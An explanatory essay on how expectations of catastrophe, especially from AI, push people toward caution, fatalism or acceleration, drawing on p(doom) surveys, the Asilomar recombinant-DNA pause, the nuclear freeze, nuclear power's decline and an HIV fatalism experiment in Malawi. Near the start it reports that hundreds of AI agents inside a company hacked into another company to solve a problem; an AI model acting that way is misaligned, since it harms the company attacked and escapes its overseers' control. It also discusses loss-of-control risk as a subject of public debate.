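# How expectations of catastrophe shape attitudes toward building powerful technology

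## What it means to expect a catastrophe

An expectation of catastrophe is the belief that a disaster affecting a whole civilisation or the entire human species is likely in the foreseeable future. People have held such beliefs about divine judgement, nuclear war and the climate, and many now hold one about artificial intelligence (AI). How such a belief affects the people who hold it, and the institutions they run, is a separate question from whether it is true.

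Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman have both warned that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, campaigns to stop anyone from building it. In 2023 he called for air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In 2015 Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and later that year he co-founded OpenAI to build advanced AI. His tone has since become more optimistic, according to an article in the British magazine New Humanist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a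 treaty proposal, quotes his 2015 warning as evidence that company leaders share the fear of extinction.

The warnings now concern existing AI systems as well as possible future ones. Companies already use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for jobs such as market research, sales calls and contract negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, reportedly by having as many as 10,000 agents work on it together. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman describes that announcement and the hundreds of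 AI-written manuscripts that followed in October, but still doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human direction.

### Caution, fatalism and acceleration

People who expect a technology to cause a catastrophe can respond with caution, by supporting efforts to slow, stop or safeguard it, or by making such efforts themselves. They can respond with fatalism, taking fewer precautions because the outcome seems fixed. Or they can respond with acceleration, building the technology sooner or faster than they otherwise would. One motive for acceleration is pre-emption, which means building a dangerous technology before a rival does.

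The words "than they otherwise would" are easy to overlook. If a laboratory would have worked just as fast without any fear of disaster, fear did not accelerate its work, even if its founders gave alarming speeches. Anyone who claims that fear speeds up a technology should give some account of what would have happened without it.

One person can combine these responses. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond human control. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field. Their companies kept building, which the signatories attributed to competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The same person can also be fatalistic. Someone who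 thinks that others will build the technology regardless has given up on preventing it, but may work even harder to build it first.

Societies divide in a similar way. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. A month earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the companies' appeals for restraint and the US Treasury's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

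Caution can mean preparing for a disaster, preventing it, or declining to build the thing that may cause it. Villagers below a volcano can only prepare. A power company that adds a second cooling system to a reactor is trying to prevent a meltdown while still running the reactor. People can decline to build only when the danger is one they would create themselves, and declining means giving up the benefits along with the risk.

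Arguments about AI often shift between these. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but wants to delay it to 2040 so that the world is ready. The treaty proposal goes further and calls for a halt to the race, binding on every relevant company and government. Few experts want to decline the technology permanently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never.

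### The parts of the belief

Two people who say they expect a catastrophe may expect different things. The belief has at least five parts: how probable the disaster is, how near it is, who or what causes it, whether anyone can avoid it, and what comes afterwards. Psychologists who measure end-of-world beliefs use five dimensions that overlap with these. Probability gets most of the attention, but the other parts may affect what people do just as much.

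People who expect a catastrophe may differ on how soon they expect it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The question researchers most often quote from surveys of their field has no deadline. An answer of 10% is relevant to next year's decisions if the deadline is 2030, but without a deadline it may be relevant only to the decisions of one's grandchildren.

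People have reason to favour different remedies depending on what they think would cause a catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) considers four possible causes: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures inside organisations, and loss of control over the AI. Public debate focuses on loss of control, but 37.9% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the research outlet Cybernews in October 2026 named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Fear of terrorists is a reason to limit who has powerful models, fear of losing control is a reason not to build them, and fear of a particular rival is a reason to build them. New Humanist describes this last pattern among AI leaders who seem to trust their own superintelligence to save humanity and are certain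 that a rival's would destroy it. Its example is Elon Musk, who in 2016 accused Google DeepMind of a philosophy that could lead to an AI dictatorship and now vouches for his own company, xAI.

Yudkowsky's claim that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" means that catastrophe is nearly certain if someone builds superhuman AI, but that the future remains open if nobody does. Taken literally, this is an argument against fatalism. However, a listener who already assumes that somebody will build it can easily misread the claim as saying that catastrophe is unavoidable.

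Expected catastrophes differ in what follows them. Extinction would leave no people, but in other cases people would survive without control over their future, and some religions expect a better world to replace this one. AI is unlike most other feared disasters because the same invention might bring ruin or something wonderful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the alarm about AI, told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", and that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through it. If he is right, stopping AI would mean giving up that future, while deflecting an asteroid would involve no such loss.

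### p(doom) and the spread of estimates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023 through the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the danger of extinction from AI "a global priority" and ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the technology's most aggressive pursuers signed. The wording allowed them to, because it ranks the danger without mentioning slowing down, stopping or refusing to build.

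People in the field express their expectations as a p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is their estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use the term loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the possible meanings of "doom", and notes that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom).

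One of the largest sets of estimates comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Newer surveys are smaller, and their respondents are no more united. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number.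 In the Cybernews survey a month earlier, more than four in ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

Other estimates are much lower. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of only 0.3% for a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The estimates differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. The institute's panel estimated the chance that at least a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, would die, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a lower threshold, with outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that threshold by 2030 under business as usual. Estimates also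 depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters thought a global catastrophe was roughly five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly.

Sources can differ even on what one person's estimate refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of human extinction. The treaty proposal quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome people could survive.

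Results also depend on who is asked and how the question is framed. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on AI extinction and found a median estimate of about 50% before the talk. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question included the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Most did not name an existential threat. A researcher may well give a p(doom) of 5% when asked for one but seldom think about it otherwise.

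Forecasters usually fix a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this does not work well for the death of everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no validated method supports probability estimates of existential risk from AI and that the figures give false precision to vague fears.

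This objection matters less for studying behaviour than for policy, because a p(doom) can be a poor forecast and still be a fair report of what somebody expects. But it may not reflect the person's own expectations either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a mean of 10.2%, with far less spread than among the researchers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and he thinks the models largely echo what people have written. People may pick up a round number in the same way. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

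### Opinion, intention and cost

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. Their opinions do correlate with fear to some extent. In Field's survey, the experts who thought that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI tended to want general AI sooner. But only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and a correlation cannot show whether low fear makes people want speed or the reverse.

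A stated intention commits a person to slightly more than a stated belief. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers at the leading laboratories would walk out together once a trigger condition was met. Signatories would keep their salaries until then, whereas Coxon has already given his up. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems fit human values, publicly backed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed at the company. Their stated beliefs are close, so a survey of beliefs alone would hardly distinguish them.

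Companies can make sacrifices too. Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether its new model, Astra, was safe, and the company released it anyway.

The effect of expecting a catastrophe also depends on who expects it. The public can vote, protest and refuse to buy. Builders decide what to train and when to release it, while states can compel builders and negotiate with one another. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to developers and to governments and other rule-setters. So the most vulnerable people mostly don't make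 the decisions. The same fear may also lead a citizen to want a pause and a government ministry to want faster development.

A state also doesn't necessarily act on what its own specialists believe. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI, yet the push continued.

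## The view that expecting catastrophe makes people careful

People usually stay away from things they think will kill them. On this view, a society builds a catastrophic technology mainly because too few of its members or leaders believe in the danger. Belief alone may not stop the work, because rivals also need a way to stop together. But nobody will look for one until they believe it is needed, so the first task is to spread the warning.

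### The case for spreading the warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat on a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies. A ruler who doubted the danger, they argue, would probably still hold back if the United States, China, Russia and other powers feared superintelligence enough to make it clear that they would meet any attempt to build it with force.

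This argument depends heavily on how likely leaders think the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though they think the real odds are far worse. But 5% is also the median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, a leader could accept the typical researcher's estimate and still go ahead. At those odds, a leader who simply weighs gains against losses will build if the gain is worth more than a nineteenth of the loss to everyone. If the chance of disaster were 95%, the gain would have to be worth more than nineteen times the loss.

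Bengio would tolerate much less risk. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable, because the outcome would be so bad. He told New Humanist that public awareness is one of the most important factors in managing catastrophic risk from AI. "When a sufficient portion of the population understands the risks, governments move," he said on Italian television in the interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), citing the early response to the pandemic. That example only partly supports his point, since the virus was already killing people when governments acted.

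Bengio's own change of mind suggests that understanding an argument about catastrophe is not enough to make someone careful. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI, following the reasoning, and carrying on with his work. He changed course only after ChatGPT came out. The argument was much the same, but his estimate of the time left before human-level AI had fallen from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. The danger had also become personal, and he writes about his young grandchild.

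Some campaigners would rather talk about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism than about extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that listeners notice when a speaker is hiding his real concern, and that the remedies for those other problems would not stop superintelligence. He reports that elected officials have often been receptive when extinction is discussed bluntly. The wider public may be less receptive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested themes on 1,063 people, and extinction was the weakest.

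The broadest public appeal of this kind came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

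The statement shows that people who agree on little else can share this fear, but not that their agreement restrains anyone. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored the same institute's March 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training.

### How people judge dangerous technologies

Psychologists have some evidence for risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels protected. The idea goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars would offset the extra safety by driving more aggressively. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, later work proved his results wrong, but the idea persisted. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted adults with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball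 cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in it.

Studies of real protective equipment have more mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews some research in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and some in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

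The argument depends on the inference that if feeling safe makes people bolder, feeling endangered should make them more careful. But most of these studies measured what happens when people gain protection. They also concern risks that one person can adjust alone and at once. A frightened driver can slow down, but a citizen who fears a technology can't directly slow the work of the laboratory building it.

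People's fear of a technology also depends on more than the number of deaths they expect from it. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine traits, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how researchers used factor analysis, a way of finding which ratings rise and fall together, and repeatedly found three factors. The most famous, which they named "dread risk", is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did not.

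Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, would have nearly all the features that make people dread nuclear power, unlike the AI that people actually use. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they accept that people associate nuclear plants with the bombs that destroyed cities, and that people associate AI, "at least for now", with benign tools like ChatGPT.

When people judge a technology dangerous, they also tend to judge it less useful. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* gives examples from the early surveys, in which people rated nuclear power and motorcycles very high in risk and very low in benefit, and did the reverse for antibiotics and vaccines. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, since few people bother with something both dangerous and useless. Slovic and his colleagues explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, in which people derive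 both judgements from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested this explanation in two experiments. In the first, they put people under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship grew stronger. In the second, information about either a technology's risks or its benefits also changed people's judgement of the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two larger studies of three technologies and found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

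A successful warning might encourage caution both by making the danger look greater and by making the benefits look smaller. Someone who sees only risks has no trade-off to weigh. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* reports that 60% of respondents in one European survey saw risks but no benefits in genetically modified food. The same mechanism can work against caution, because excitement about what a technology could do may lead someone to judge it safe. The effect is also stronger in some people than in others. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) tied this difference mainly to cognitive reflection, the tendency to check one's first intuitive answer.

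All of these are ratings on questionnaires, and people do not always pay to avoid what they dread. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) examined when people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In earlier insurance experiments, people were more willing to insure against small, likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. If a danger seems improbable enough, many people treat its probability as zero.

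### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. Within two years Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a practical way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories could soon do what Berg had planned.

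In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced it with rules that required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

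The Asilomar rules slowed research modestly. The US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines in 1976. Two years later, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Meanwhile, the company Genentech became the first to make human insulin in bacteria, using synthetic DNA that the guidelines did not cover. By then biologists were testing the danger directly. They found that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus hardly ever infected mice, and the institutes began to relax the rules.

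The people who asked for this pause clearly acted out of fear, since they were among those best placed to gain from the experiments. Berg and his colleagues thought a catastrophe was possible and that nobody knew enough to rule it out, but they did not expect one. Their view was closer to Bengio's 1% than to Yudkowsky's near certainty.

Other conditions also made restraint easier. The field was small and mostly publicly funded, and biologists who waited a few months risked losing credit for a discovery rather than putting a company out of business. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents, and many scientists wanted to write their own rules before politicians did. Even so, James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at the meeting for lifting the halt. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also fear what they are building, but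 they work for firms that would lose customers and investors if they stopped while their competitors continued.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many Americans feared that the two countries were drifting toward war, and her proposal became a mass movement. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Ten states put a freeze on the ballot that autumn, and voters in nine of them supported it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour.

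On 20 November 1983, around 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film broadcast by ABC about a nuclear attack on the area around Lawrence, Kansas. The setting was realistic because, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the air force had 150 Minuteman II missiles at a base just across the border in Missouri.

Trippenbach and colleagues list the film among those that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public. They think it succeeded, while warnings about AI have not, because people had already seen photographs of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But researchers at George Washington University who polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast found almost no change in their opinions on defence policy. The film also cannot have caused the movement's referendum victories, which came a year earlier.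 It may have made people think and talk more about a fear they already had.

President Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to ensure there was never a nuclear war. A supporter of the nuclear freeze could share the aim of preventing war and still be appalled by the commitment to deterrence. American Pershing II missiles began to arrive in West Germany the week the film was broadcast.

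Opponents of a nuclear freeze said it would lock in a Soviet lead in medium-range missiles in Europe. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its arsenal, so that prediction was never tested. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy that whole class of missile. Public fear probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, and his own fear of nuclear war was sincere, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the weak Soviet economy also helped bring about the treaty.

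The public's fear did not last either. Thirty-five years after the film, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that Americans had largely forgotten about nuclear weapons, though thousands remained. If restraint depends on people staying frightened, it needs to work quickly or produce a treaty or agency that outlasts the fear.

### The decline of nuclear power

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. They then ordered none for about thirty years and cancelled more than a hundred earlier orders. People feared meltdowns, radiation and waste, and after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 they could cite real accidents. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts nuclear power as a technology that existing institutions have paused for a long time.

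Fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a decade of construction, and builders regularly overran their budgets. Fear contributed to some of those overruns, because regulators changed safety requirements during construction and opponents delayed plants in court. But France, whose government wanted to depend less on imported oil, built more than fifty reactors in roughly the same years.

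Closures are better evidence of the effect of fear, since the owners of a finished plant have already paid to build it. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and then shut its reactors. Germany decided to speed up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and closed its last three plants in 2023. In both countries, voters and governments gave up working power stations, at a real cost, because they feared a disaster.

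Coal smoke kills people every year, even without accidents. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. By the same reasoning, many of the nuclear plants that were never built would also have saved lives.

Fear of catastrophe seems to restrain people best when they have substitutes for the technology and no enemy who gains from their restraint. It led many countries to give up nuclear reactors, which could have harmed a region, but the nuclear powers kept weapons that could destroy civilisation. A country that closes a power station loses some electricity, which it can replace, whereas a government that gives up its bombs may feel defenceless against a rival.

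Writers disagree about how often societies reject a technology. *The Futility of Prohibition* lists crossbows, vaccines, electricity and the internet among inventions that were once widely banned, and concludes that history shows how hard it is to refuse a technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines cases in which people hesitated despite strong reasons to go ahead, including nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Scientists and activists have largely prevented even research on geoengineering, although no law explicitly forbids it.

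Failed bans are easier to notice than technologies that people abandoned early, because the banned products are now widely sold and the abandoned ones left few traces. AI Impacts argues that regulators can prevent an invention far more easily than they can stop its spread, since a country that copies an existing design already knows that it works. That is mildly encouraging for those who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

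### The charge that fear restrains too much

Critics of the AI warnings have good reason to worry about a false alarm if fear can stop a useful technology. Peter Thiel, a technology investor with stakes in several AI companies, was among the first to warn that fear-driven regulation of AI could do more harm than good, according to New Humanist. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that exaggerated fears already do harm. For example, he says companies training large models have used these fears to push governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release their models openly.

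Restrictions on much less frightening products have also protected established industries. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, which benefited its dairy farmers. When a law protects both the public and an industry, lawmakers may find it hard to tell which purpose they are serving.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of the complaint. They believe regulators destroyed the American nuclear industry, and that the Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. But they argue that a society that over-regulates housing and hairdressing can clearly stop a technology if it wants to, and should save that power for a technology that would kill everyone. They would keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, make exceptions for medical AI, and speed up progress in other fields to compensate.

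The usual defence of extreme caution is that some losses are irreversible. A society that delays a safe technology by mistake can build it later, but one that builds a fatal technology cannot undo the mistake. Bengio makes this argument about AI, writing that people cannot wait for irreversible damage before changing course and that AI's benefits cannot compensate for a possible existential catastrophe.

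The argument is sound for a delay that is short and does little harm, but weaker for a long one. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible, though a far smaller loss than extinction. Bengio's 1% rule is also hard to apply, because someone can assert a 1% chance of disaster about many technologies, and nobody can reliably distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Refusing to build a technology may also be risky if that technology could have prevented some other catastrophe.

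Enforcing a ban could be dangerous. As Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* points out, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to outlaw AI research and destroy rogue data centres, with air strikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. That risk is worth taking if they are right that the alternative is certain death, but if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the policy might well be more dangerous than the technology. So Bengio's threshold can justify a careful pause, but it can't by itself justify every means of enforcing one.

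The defence also assumes that a society which stops by mistake will find out and start again. Biologists did so within a few years, because they could test modified bacteria in sealed laboratories and the people who had asked for the rules wanted to get back to work. Nuclear power took decades to recover in the United States, even as its safety record accumulated. A pause on superintelligence may be closer to the nuclear case. Bengio says that nobody has any experience with machines more capable than people to draw on in learning what is safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years might be enough time. The October 2025 statement would also lift its prohibition only with public support, which people who dread a technology may withhold long after scientists are satisfied.

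A legislature can guard against this by giving an emergency law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make their case again. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may suspend freedoms and forget to restore them. It calls for laws on superintelligence to be limited and reversible, and criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews but setting no expiry date for its rules.

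## The view that expecting catastrophe makes people give up

Campaigners who spread warnings count on fear to make people more careful, but on this view, too much fear makes them fatalistic instead. A smoker who learns that he has terminal lung cancer has little reason to quit, and someone who thinks AI will end the world whatever she does may see equally little reason to restrain it.

Some people may become fatalistic because they calculate that one more risk adds little if they are probably doomed anyway. Others may stop investing in a future they don't expect to see. And some may try not to think about the danger because they are very frightened and have nothing useful to do about it.

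### Why a greater risk can make care seem pointless

The calculation comes from the economics of disease. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) sets it out for a person deciding how much unprotected sex to have when each act carries some risk of HIV.

If the risk of infection from one exposure is x, the chance of escaping infection n times in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the virus at some point is P = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. But the decision depends on how much one more exposure adds to P. An extra exposure makes a difference only to someone who would otherwise have escaped, so it adds x multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others.

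Suppose a woman has already been exposed to HIV once. If she thinks each exposure carries a 10% risk of infection, another one adds 9 percentage points to her estimated chance of being infected, which is 10% of the 90% chance that she is still healthy. If she thinks the risk is 50%, another exposure adds 25 points. At 90% it adds only 9, because she is probably infected already, and at 100% it adds nothing. So a woman who thinks HIV is extremely contagious may have no more reason to be careful than one who thinks it is fairly hard to catch.

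Kerwin treats exposure as something people can adjust by small amounts. A higher risk per exposure, x, then increases the expected harm from slightly more exposure only until x reaches 1 − exp(−1/n), where n is the number of exposures and exp(−1/n) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −1/n. This turning point is a risk of 63% for one exposure and 22% for four. People who come to believe in a higher risk should take fewer chances below the turning point, as the theory of risk compensation predicts, and more chances above it.

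A person may also expect future exposures to HIV that she can't avoid, because condoms break and some people can't refuse a partner. She may then conclude that she will be infected however careful she is the rest of the time. Kerwin, in a World Bank blog post, offers this reasoning as a partial explanation for why people in Malawi used condoms for only 12% of sex acts, even though more than one in ten had HIV and people were very afraid of it.

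### The experiment in Malawi

Kerwin tested the model in 2012 in 70 villages in the Zomba district of southern Malawi. His interviewers asked 1,503 sexually active adults about their behaviour and beliefs. In half of the villages, they then explained that on average about 10% of people who regularly have unprotected sex with an infected partner catch HIV within a year. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 per act. The median person had overestimated the risk per act by a factor of nearly a thousand, and almost half of the sample thought a single exposure was certain to infect them. Malawian schoolbooks may have contributed, since the only passage on the transmission rate in the secondary-school course on HIV prevention describes a young woman who caught the virus the first time she had sex.

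Interviewers spoke to 1,292 of these people again one to four months later. On average, those who had heard the true figure reported 11% more sex than the control group, as risk compensation predicts. Kerwin also ranked everyone by their original estimate of the risk from one unprotected act with an attractive local person, which depends on how contagious and how common they thought HIV was. In the most pessimistic tenth, people who heard the reassuring true figure reported 49% less sex. The drop was larger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment, which fits the model, since they had more past exposures to worry about.

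The most pessimistic tenth was only 112 people, who reported their own behaviour from memory. Nearly half of the gap between its informed and uninformed members arose because the uninformed ones reported more sex than before, up from 1.9 to 2.6 acts a week. The trial's registry entry, *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information* (Kerwin, 2020), dates from eight years after the fieldwork, so it cannot show which comparisons Kerwin had planned in advance. However, he used the same measures of belief and behaviour as in a paper he had written before the experiment.

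The villagers did not follow the formula closely either. It predicts a gradual change with a fairly low turning point, but they changed direction abruptly, at a perceived risk above 80%. Kerwin suggests people may use a cruder rule, assuming they are safe up to some number of exposures and certainly infected after that.

His experiment also reassured people rather than frightening them. The model treats the two effects as symmetric, but people may not respond that way. A survey experiment by Jesper Akesson and colleagues, which Kerwin cites, comes closer to testing alarm. When they led people to believe that Covid-19 was more contagious, those people became less willing to practise social distancing. However, the experiment measured only stated willingness, and the effect did not vary with people's initial beliefs as the model predicts.

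So most people did not respond fatalistically, even in a population that hugely overestimated the danger. The fatalistic minority could still matter a great deal, because a small number of high-risk people may spread much of the HIV. Similarly, fatalism among the few people who run AI companies could be dangerous even if the public were cautious.

### The added risk of one more builder

Kerwin's arithmetic also applies to a company deciding whether to build a dangerous technology alongside its rivals. The risk the company adds is how much its decision to build raises the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose four rivals will build regardless, and each of the five companies has the same independent chance x of destroying the world. The fifth company then adds x(1 − x)⁴, the chance that the other four don't destroy the world and it does.

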